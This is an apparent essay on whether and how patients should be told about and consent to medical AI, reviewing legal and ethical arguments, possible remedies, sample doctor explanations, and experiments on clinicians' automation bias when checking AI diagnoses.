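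Cohen therefore finds a duty to disclose most plausible when the patient asks and the doctor misleads him, when the program largely controls the decision, when it serves a goal that may conflict with the patient's health, or when the doctor has no good grounds for believing the program accurate. Even then, most claims would fail, because the patient must also show that the undisclosed risk materialised and that he, or a prudent person in his place, would have decided differently.

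This argument rests mainly on the comparison with lectures and journal articles, which is imperfect. A journal article is about other patients, while the program's output is about this man, so it is more like the opinion of a colleague who has read his file. Cohen considers a case in which a young doctor phones an experienced mentor, accepts the mentor's diagnosis without understanding the reasons, and does not mention the call to the patient. Cohen is unsure whether this wrongs the patient. Much seems to depend on what the young doctor did next. If he examined the patient again and came to see why the mentor was right, the diagnosis is now his own, but if he merely repeated it, the patient is relying on somebody he has never heard of. By the same reasoning, the less a doctor checks a program's result, the stronger the patient's claim to know about it.

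In France, article L. 4001-3 already requires that patients be told about some medical AI. The American debate is still relevant to what else doctors should tell them, to software the article does not cover, and to whether a patient's consent to care is invalid if the doctor did not mention the AI.

### The debate since 2024

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and her Stanford colleagues argue that many patients do consider the use of AI to be material. In one survey they rely on, quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on AI. But they do not want doctors to disclose every tool. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they think this would be impractical, might overwhelm patients and could erode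 trust.

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors do nothing wrong by not telling patients about software that only supports their decisions. He argues that surveys cannot establish a duty to disclose, because patients sometimes care about things they have no claim to know; in a homophobic society, for example, many might refuse care on learning that their doctor was gay. He also considers it irrational to distrust an algorithm that outperforms people, so a "reasonable" patient would not. If a program is unsafe, in his view, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it, since telling patients about the danger would only shift responsibility onto them.

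The last point is strong, but the other two don't fully support Hatherley's conclusion. A program's error rate, unlike a doctor's sexuality, bears on whether a diagnosis is right. Distrust is irrational only if the program performs well for patients like this one. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues point out in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) that people from groups underrepresented in a model's training or validation data may have good reason to doubt it.

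A published reply to Hatherley, *Materiality and practicality*, disputes some of his reasoning but agrees that doctors need not disclose AI upfront in every case. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* bases the case for disclosure on honesty. A doctor should answer truthfully when asked, and should mention AI if it matters to the particular patient, even though most people would not care. But a patient who would object may not know there is anything to ask about.

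Much recent writing takes an intermediate position. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke agrees with Cohen that American doctrine imposes no duty in most cases, but recommends "proportionate transparency". *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a November 2026 review, recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis or treatment choice, without requiring a signed form for every background algorithm.

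Clinicians' main worry is where consent requirements would stop. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study from April 2026, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. The concern about burden is fair, but a diagnostic program, unlike a suture, may influence what the surgeon believes is wrong with the patient.

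### What makes consent difficult

#### Results that nobody in the room can explain

Few doctors could explain to a patient how a neural network reads an X-ray. But doctors also recommend aspirin without explaining its mechanism, and patients can still consent to it. Cohen contrasts aspirin with a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. A doctor cannot explain how either one works, but she has good evidence that aspirin is effective. On this view, a patient can consent to the use of an algorithm that the doctor cannot explain, as long as the doctor can point to proper testing.

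Testing measures a program's average accuracy, but the patient wants to know whether his own result is correct. If the doctor can't see why the program found no fracture, she can't know whether it overlooked something unusual in his wrist. She can still tell him how often the program is wrong, on whom the manufacturer tested it, and what in his case supports or contradicts the result.

A doctor may instead have no reasons of her own. Hatherley observes that disclosure does not solve this problem, because the doctor could still say only that the AI told her so. In his view, the real fault is that she gave the output too much weight. That seems right, but a patient who hears "the program says so and I can't add anything" at least learns that he should ask for another opinion.

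In 1989, the bioethicist Howard Brody proposed a more demanding standard, which Cohen discusses. A doctor would have to reason aloud, in words the patient understands, and answer questions until the patient is satisfied. She would have to mention the program whenever it contributed to her recommendation. It is less clear whether she could meet the standard when the program is opaque. She could if she only has to explain why she trusts the program, but not if she must explain why it reached its result.

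#### Software that changes afterwards

"Locked" programs stop learning before they reach patients, while adaptive programs continue to learn from new data. Hatherley confines his argument to locked programs, which he describes as the only kind that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration could then approve. But manufacturers release new versions of locked programs, and even an unchanged program can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat a different population.

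This matters much more for a man with diabetes whose doctor uses a program to adjust his insulin for years than for a patient whose doctor examines his wrist once. The man with diabetes may agree in January to a program with a certain error rate and by June be following the advice of a different one, without anyone having asked him about the change.

#### Tools without a separate choice

In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello describes a program that looks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scans 60 factors in hospital patients' records every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts a risk of 25% or more. That is 96 scans a day for each patient, and asking permission for each scan would make no sense.

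In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) contrast such alerts with a mental health chatbot that screens people for depression before they book a therapy appointment. A patient can decline the chatbot and still see a therapist. Patients and clinicians typically cannot opt out of an alert built into the record system, so a hospital that asked patients to consent to it would be offering them a choice they do not have.

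#### Value judgements inside a recommendation

IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", based mainly on clinical guidelines and expertise from a New York cancer centre. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a July 2026 review, reports that Watson's agreement with hospital cancer teams ranged from 23% to 96% across studies. Agreement was generally lower for older patients and those with advanced disease, who often have to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

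The ethicist Rosalind McDougall objected in 2019 that Watson prioritized length of life, which some patients value less than quality of life. Such a ranking can replace the patient's priorities with someone else's without anyone noticing.

Invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose that 90% of men are alive ten years after prostate surgery and 88% after monitoring, and that lasting side effects trouble 40% of the survivors in the surgery group but only 10% in the monitoring group. A program that counts only survival puts surgery first. Now let *k* be the share of life's value that a particular man thinks he would lose to the side effects:

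value of surgery = 0.90(1 − 0.4k)

value of monitoring = 0.88(1 − 0.1k)

Monitoring is better for him once *k* exceeds about 0.07, so a man who thinks incontinence would make his life even a tenth worse should reject the program's first choice, although the program has made no factual error.

Hatherley replies that textbooks contain value judgements too, and that doctor and patient can still discuss the options as long as the doctor knows which priorities are built into the program. That condition is hard to meet, because a ranked list doesn't show the priorities behind it. The doctor in Cohen's prostate case explained every risk of the operation, but the patient could not know that a different weighting might have put monitoring first. Disclosure is especially useful here because the patient can say what matters to him without any technical knowledge.

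#### Signatures without understanding

Hospitals could add a paragraph on AI to the forms that patients sign on arrival. Spector-Bagdady and London note that these forms have become so long that patients rarely read or understand them, and that anyone who refuses to sign usually gets no care at that clinic. Cohen adds that when researchers test patients, most have not understood even careful explanations.

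Interactive tools and checks of understanding are more reliable ways to inform patients than simplified consent forms. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, cite a systematic review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved patients' comprehension. So did all three methods in which clinicians tested patients' understanding or asked them to explain the information back. When researchers in Korea used a language model to shorten consent documents for liver surgery, the text became easier to read on two measures, but reviewers rated its description of the risks lower.

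#### Emergencies, children and people who lack capacity

An unconscious woman arrives with a suspected stroke, and a program flags a blocked artery on her brain scan. Nobody can ask her about the program, and treatment should not wait. But Koliou and colleagues stress that urgency alone does not remove the need for consent. A conscious patient who can decide must still have the chance to do so, even if the explanation lasts twenty seconds. Once the unconscious woman recovers, the doctor can explain the program's role to her. Although this explanation is not consent, it lets her question the result and any later treatment based on it.

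With children, parents normally give permission, and the child takes part as far as age and understanding allow. The facts to disclose may also differ. If developers trained a fracture program mostly on adults, a "no fracture" result is weaker evidence for a seven-year-old. The parents need to know that more than they need to know that the program exists. Someone with dementia may be unable to weigh a program's error rate but still able to say that he fears pain more than a scan. Software may help explain things to him or his family, but Koliou and colleagues reject any use of it to determine whether he has the capacity to decide.

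### Five remedies

#### Notice only

Informing patients about AI without asking for their consent takes little effort, and it fits the French duty to inform. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 article on AI in medical imaging, notes that a patient who knows about the software can ask better questions, seek a second opinion, and report errors that others would miss. Cohen suggests that having to disclose AI may also change how hospitals behave, even if no one understands the notice. Before telling patients about a program, a hospital must know that it uses the program and have something defensible to say about it.

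Notice does little about value judgements, since "we use AI" tells the man with prostate cancer nothing about what the program favours.

#### Specific consent

A hospital could ask for separate agreement to each use of AI. This makes sense where patients have a real alternative and the choice depends on their values, as with the depression chatbot, an experimental program, or a fully automated reading offered alongside a human one. It is harder to justify for routine tools. In a department with 150 patients a day, a three-minute conversation with each would take seven and a half hours of staff time, and most patients would agree without much thought.

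Koliou and colleagues propose grading software by what it does, with more safeguards at each level. The scale runs from editing a leaflet behind the scenes, through answering patients' questions, to predicting an individual's risks and ranking treatments. They designed it for surgery, and nobody has tested it in practice. Still, it puts the most safeguards where an error could change the patient's choice.

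#### Continuing consent

Continuing consent means that a clinician renews the patient's agreement as the care or the software changes, instead of treating one agreement as permanent. It extends the CCNE's idea of consent as a process to the tools themselves. For the man on insulin, the doctor might reopen the discussion when:

- the program takes on a larger role, for example by setting doses that it used to suggest;
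- an update noticeably changes its errors or its aims for patients like him;
- the hospital discovers that an earlier result was wrong;
- his own health or priorities change.

Koliou and colleagues make a similar recommendation for AI-assisted consent materials. Hospitals should retest the software after important updates and, if patients have received inaccurate information, consider whether those patients need a correction.

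Asking patients to renew their consent after every update would produce too many notices. A patient whose care involved five programs, each updated monthly, would receive 60 a year and read almost none. The hospital therefore has to seek renewed consent only when a change matters to the patient, which requires it to test updates and record which version it used for whom. Continuing consent also gives patients less power than the name implies, because the hospital can't keep an old version running for one patient. After an update, the patient can accept the new program or return to doses that the doctor works out by hand.

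#### A right to refuse or to contest

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have made the best-known case for a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They base it on the doctor's role in helping patients form and act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and "rational concerns" about what AI may do to society. A patient might reasonably fear, for instance, that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, and should not have to contribute to that to get care.

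The appeal to society's future has attracted the most criticism. Hatherley considers it far too broad. Patients also have rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers limit treatment to control costs, and nobody thinks this entitles them to opt out. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) supports the right but rejects this basis for it, because someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion to decide whether their concerns were rational. The argument from values holds up better, because patients who want their doctor to weigh treatments with them without an algorithm's ranked list are asking for something that directly affects their own care.

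Hatherley distinguishes a weak right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI alone from a strong right to refuse any AI involvement. The weak right resembles the European rule on automated decisions and is easy to honour where a doctor already makes the decision. The strong right becomes harder to honour as manufacturers build machine learning into more scanners.

Contesting a result is often more practical than refusing the program. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients should be entitled to a second opinion, though not necessarily from a doctor, so another program could give it. A second program would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, and two programs trained on similar X-rays may well miss the same faint fracture.

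In slides for a lecture in Basel, Holm (2024) lists the rights to know, to contest effectively, to get a second opinion and to refuse AI. The other rights depend on the right to know, since patients cannot contest a result unless they know that a program produced it and who is responsible for the decision. Ploug and his co-authors have since called for rights to request an explanation and to withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. Their reason is that patients differ in how they value accuracy, freedom from bias and the role of AI, and system safety rules cannot capture those differences.

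#### Silence about routine tools, with stricter approval

If patients can't judge a program, perhaps regulators and hospitals should judge it for them, without giving them the details. Cohen points out that a duty to disclose poorly tested AI would mainly be an indirect way to make hospitals test it, and asks why the law should not simply require the tests. This argument is convincing for the sepsis alert, because a patient gains much more from an alert that works than from reading a paragraph about it.

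Stricter regulatory approval could replace consent for tools that detect things, but not for tools that choose between treatments. Regulators can judge whether a program is accurate enough for a population, but they cannot decide how much incontinence one man would accept for a slightly better chance of survival. Not telling patients about the software can also damage their trust if they later learn about it from a newspaper or a lawsuit.

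### Refusal when no human-only service remains

Cohen imagines a future in which no doctor within reach diagnoses patients without AI. Patients could still reject the AI's recommendation, so they would formally keep the right to consent, but the only alternative might be no care. He does not find this troubling if the software improves results. Medicine has replaced many tests with better ones, and patients have no right to the old ones.

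The comparison is persuasive for instruments, but less so for a patient who objects to software determining the outcome, because he is asking for a person's judgement rather than an older machine. A hospital could meet this request even if every scanner used AI, as long as it still employed someone able to make the judgement.

Temsah and colleagues distinguish two things a patient who refuses AI may want. One is to keep software away from his data or his care, which is a claim to be left alone and often a strong one. The other is for the hospital to provide a different service, which takes staff, time and equipment from other patients. Temsah and colleagues conclude that hospitals should respect a refusal where this is safe and feasible, but need not maintain a complete second system without AI.

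For the man with the wrist, refusal could mean several things:

| What he asks for | What the hospital can offer |
|---|---|
| That the doctor read the film before she sees the program's result | Easy, if the software can hide the result |
| That no program analyse his film | Possible, if staff can switch the analysis off for one patient |
| That a radiologist read it without AI | Perhaps only the next morning, with a splint until then |
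| That no AI play any part in the imaging | Possibly no scan at all, if the scanner uses AI to build its images |

The doctor should tell the patient which of these options is available, and what its disadvantages would be for him, before he chooses. A reading by someone who is out of practice at working without the algorithm might be worse than he expects.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that a patient who refuses AI should not receive inferior care as a result. No hospital can promise this literally, because if the program improves care, care without it is worse. A hospital could instead guarantee that care without the program meets the ordinary standard of medicine, and that nobody makes it needlessly slow or poor to discourage patients from asking for it.

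### Whether consent can excuse missing oversight

A hospital without a radiologist at night might ask patients to sign a statement that software alone will read their X-rays. Under European data-protection law, explicit consent can sometimes make an automated decision lawful, but that doesn't settle whether the arrangement is acceptable.

Spector-Bagdady and London argue that consent can turn an operation that would otherwise be an assault into treatment, but it cannot make a poorly tested program reliable. Patients are also unable to assess or fix the program's flaws. On their account, the hospital must establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before it makes sense to ask which choices belong to the patient. Hatherley fears that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid blame by claiming that they did their duty when they told the patient.

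Unproven treatments are an awkward counterexample, because people with terminal cancer consent to drugs that nobody has fully tested. Cohen compares these drugs to a program that has little data on a patient's ethnic group but may still be better than any alternative. But patients usually take experimental drugs because they have no proven options left. The man with the injured wrist still has one, because a radiologist arrives at eight in the morning. None is available sooner because of a staffing decision.

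A patient's consent would mean more if the hospital offered him two adequate services. Suppose the hospital had tested the program on its own patients and found it as accurate as its radiologists, and he could have the program's reading of his scan at once or a radiologist's the next day. He might sensibly choose the program so that he could go home sooner. He would be accepting a known risk to save time, and the hospital would still have to monitor the program and answer for its faults. If he had to accept the program or leave without any reading, his signature would show only that he was in pain and had nowhere else to go for care.

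### Two explanations in plain words

In the emergency department, the doctor needs less than a minute. She might say:

> "A computer program has checked your X-ray and found no break. I've looked as well and can't see one. But it hurts just where small breaks are easy to miss, so I'm not sure. A radiologist will look at the picture tomorrow. I'd like to put a splint on tonight. You could also have a scan, or go home without a splint, but if there is a break it might heal badly. What do you use that hand for?"

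The patient consents to the splint, not to the software, knowing that the program's result conflicts with the examination. The doctor should promise a radiologist's reading only if the hospital provides one.

The answer to her last question can change the decision. If he thinks a missed fracture would be *r* times as bad as a needless splint, he should take the splint whenever the chance of a fracture is above 1/(1 + *r*). That threshold is 20% for someone who puts *r* at 4 and 5% for a pianist who puts it at 19, although the program displays the same "no fracture" to both.

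The man with prostate cancer has weeks to decide, and the program has gone further than describing an image. His doctor should tell him more:

> "We can take the prostate out, or leave it and watch it closely, and both are reasonable. The program we use puts surgery first. It ranks treatments by how long men live, and it doesn't count leaking urine or trouble with erections, which are more common after surgery. It was also tested on few men over 75, so I trust it less at your age. I can't tell you exactly how it weighed your results, but I can explain why I think both choices are sensible. What would bother you most over the next ten years? Once we've talked about that, I'll tell you what I'd suggest, and you can see another doctor before you decide."

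Here the doctor discloses what the program is designed to achieve, because that aim could push the patient towards an operation he doesn't want. She admits what she cannot explain and then gives her own reasons. If he asks her to set the ranking aside, she can do so with little loss, since the evidence on surgery and monitoring doesn't depend on it. If she could not give her own reasons for either option, he would need a different doctor, because a longer explanation of the software would not help him.

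## Experiments on clinicians who check AI

Experiments now show how often doctors correct an AI system's errors and how often they replace its correct results with wrong ones, which provides real values for the error formula. In the two studies detailed enough to calculate both rates, doctors reached the right answer in only 22% and 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and gave a wrong answer in roughly 7% and 10% of the cases where it was right.

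### Advice with planted errors

In a summer 2025 experiment, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

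After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 points across all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Not all of that difference is automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice on those cases. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT would probably have scored lower than that group too. Separating the effect of flawed advice from the effect of having no help would require a group working without AI.

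An earlier American experiment had such a baseline. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to find the cause of acute breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A sound model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by about 11. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations also pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

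The most dramatic figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was making suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This experiment too compared right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice.

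Experience protected readers more in a later study that used a real product's own false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, with and without a commercial program that looks for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). The program raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Without the program, trainees were certain that the falsely marked spot was not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, but with it they were certain in only 7. Very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

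The trainees also gained the most from the program, which raised the share of true aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. The three readers who most needed the program were therefore also the least able to correct its errors. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three readers at each level of experience, but the pattern is a problem for a rule that leaves the check to whoever is on duty at night.

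Doctors may not discover an AI system's error later, either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a July 2026 paper, an AI system wrongly labelled some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug that worked. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. Acting on the label produced results that seemed to confirm it. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of its reliability made no detectable difference.

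### Errors the AI makes by itself

A doctor and an AI system can give the same wrong answer without the doctor having copied it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested for copying in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The diagnostic assistant ran in all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half, so the rest served as a comparison in which they could not have copied it.

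The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. The doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, doctors would have made most of the matching errors without seeing the suggestion, because the cases were hard for both them and the assistant.

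Pathologists who examine lung tissue show the same overlap more clearly. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of these cases. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 and the AI's wrong one in 93. But in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without the AI, so it changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one only 12 times. Automation bias was rare in this trial, and the check failed mainly because the pathologists did not know the right diagnosis themselves.

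In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 questions to each of 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of a language model called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

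The physicians failed to adopt the right answer in 36% of the cases where they were initially wrong and CORA was right, and gave up the right answer in 35% of the cases where the reverse was true. Their average performance improved because CORA was more accurate than they were, which made the first kind of case far more common (171 against 48).

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who had its help. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the cases where it was right. The data therefore support giving doctors AI but count against requiring a doctor to check it, at least for questions like these, with a fixed list of answers and no patient to examine.

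In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis by GPT-4 in one of three forms: by itself or with a very brief explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or at the top of a ranked list of five diagnoses. The table lists their results alongside those of the other studies.

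| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Doctor right although the AI was wrong | Doctor wrong although the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2.3% | 22% | About 7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 20% | At most 70% | 6–9% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, diagnosis alone | 25% | At most 69–75% | 10–19% |
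| Spitzer and colleagues, ranked list | 35% | At most 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 38% | At most 43% | Not reported |

The figures marked "at most" are upper limits because the researchers recorded only whether doctors avoided the AI's wrong diagnosis, and a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another. Many radiologists must have done so in the radiology experiment, since GPT-4 alone outscored every group of them.

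With the values in the first two rows, the error formula implies that a check by these doctors would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time. CORA's error rate was half that figure, and the lung program's was a tenth of it.

### Doctor, AI, and doctor with AI

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, to test whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses. Fifty American physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those with the usual reference tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with the usual tools.

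One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use a chatbot. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the clinician's, pointed out disagreements and invited discussion. They tested it with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first and then saw it scored 82%, and the unaided answers scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted groups' scores. The better design closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, but doctors using it still did not perform measurably better than the AI alone.

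The gap reappeared with a stronger model and harder questions. The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised trial in which 101 American generalists were given cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but these still scored below those of leading models working alone. The doctors often left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the AI achieved, so each evidently included useful steps that the other had missed.

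Wu and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the AI systems' potentially severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test missing from the plan. A clinician who only checks whether each line of the plan is correct will miss these errors. To catch them, she has to draw up her own plan first, which takes about as long as working without the AI.

#### Why two sources of information can be worse than one

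In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues investigated why AI advice sometimes makes doctors perform worse, even though in theory they can always ignore it. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Judged by agreement with a panel of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Their readings improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

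Agarwal and colleagues explain this result by two errors. The first, which they call automation neglect, is that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. The second is that the radiologists treated the two opinions as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose pneumonia is as likely as not, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow that puts the odds at four to one. The AI analyses the same shadow and also gives four to one. If these were independent pieces of evidence, the odds would be sixteen to one, or 94%. Because both opinions rest on the same shadow, the odds should stay near four to one, or 80%, and a radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be too sure of her diagnosis.

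According to their model, automation neglect alone would waste some of the benefit of AI but could not make a doctor perform worse, while counting the same evidence twice could. In a later experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability, and people again gave it too little weight.

Overall, the experiments do not show that clinicians simply trust AI too much. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. In medicine, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI beat neither the AI alone nor the better of the two, according to Medical Economics. A duty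 to check is therefore most likely to help with mediocre programs, which many people would prefer to ban.

### From the experiment to the hospital

Doctors who received the flawed set in the Pakistani trial saw errors in half the recommendations, while a pathologist using the lung program would see an error in about one result in 44. People become suspicious after catching a serious error and probably relax after forty correct results in a row, so doctors may look more vigilant in experiments with frequent errors than they are at work. Dratsch and colleagues, however, built up trust with ten correct suggestions before giving any misleading ones, which has the opposite effect.

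Planted errors also differ in kind from a program's own. A researcher can plant an absurd diagnosis in an easy case, where a careful doctor should notice it. A program's own errors tend to occur in cases the doctor also gets wrong, as the 81 pathology readings showed. For the man with the wrist, this overlap matters more than the average accuracy of either reader. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, cites an emergency-department sample in which the AI and the emergency physicians each found 87.5% of 48 fractures and so missed six. If they missed the same six, a second look at the film is useless, but if they missed different ones, the two together could find all 48.

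Vignettes also remove much of what a doctor contributes, because the doctor cannot physically examine the patient. In the chest X-ray experiment, the clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, but the AI's predictions did not. This is the best experimental support for the belief that doctors have useful information the program lacks. It supports a check by someone who has examined the patient much more than a check by a remote radiologist who sees only the film and the program's result.

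Clinicians may defer to AI alarms more in practice than in experiments, where mistakes hurt nobody and lead to no lawsuits. Two of the nine radiologists who looked for aneurysms said legal worries would make them follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. But clinicians at work also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 field trial, experts judged about 92% of 1,000 reviewed AI warnings mostly or entirely sound, and clinicians fully followed fewer than 20%.

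Several of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced, so their scores for the AI alone are almost certainly too low for current models. Doctors' behaviour should change more slowly, and unless doctors become more selective, progress in AI weakens the case for checking every result.

### Training and explanations

Legislators commonly respond to automation bias by requiring training. The Pakistani trial shows that doctors can still be susceptible to this bias after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show whether training reduces the bias. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 doctors in that trial had training in AI.

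Awareness of how AI affects one's own judgment may be especially hard to teach. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that when 185 medical students worked on cases before and after seeing AI output, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the AI had changed their answers, but apparently not whether it had improved them.

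Explanations have had mixed results. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. Biased models lowered these clinicians' accuracy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 11 for clinicians who did not see the images, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports in its survey of the evidence that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

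Explanations in words look more promising. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, while a diagnosis alone or a ranked list of five diagnoses did not clearly improve accuracy. The list misled radiologists most. When its first choice was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and so discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

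GPT-4 made different errors in each format, and its step-by-step answers were right more often. The advantage of the step-by-step format survived a statistical correction for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this excludes the cases where AI support could make the most difference. It remains partly unclear whether the radiologists reasoned better or just received more accurate advice.

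Citations can lead physicians to accept an AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones. In the dermatology study, physicians who were initially wrong adopted CORA's right answer in 77% of cases when they thought a cited source supported it, and in 34% when they did not. When CORA was wrong, physicians who were initially right kept their answer in 35% of cases when they thought a source supported CORA, and in 92% when they did not. The second comparison covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they had already changed their minds. Still, requiring an AI to show its sources would not help a doctor who thinks a real article supports a wrong conclusion.

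### Showing uncertainty and deciding first

General warnings about an AI system do little to stop clinicians from following its mistakes. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a score with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

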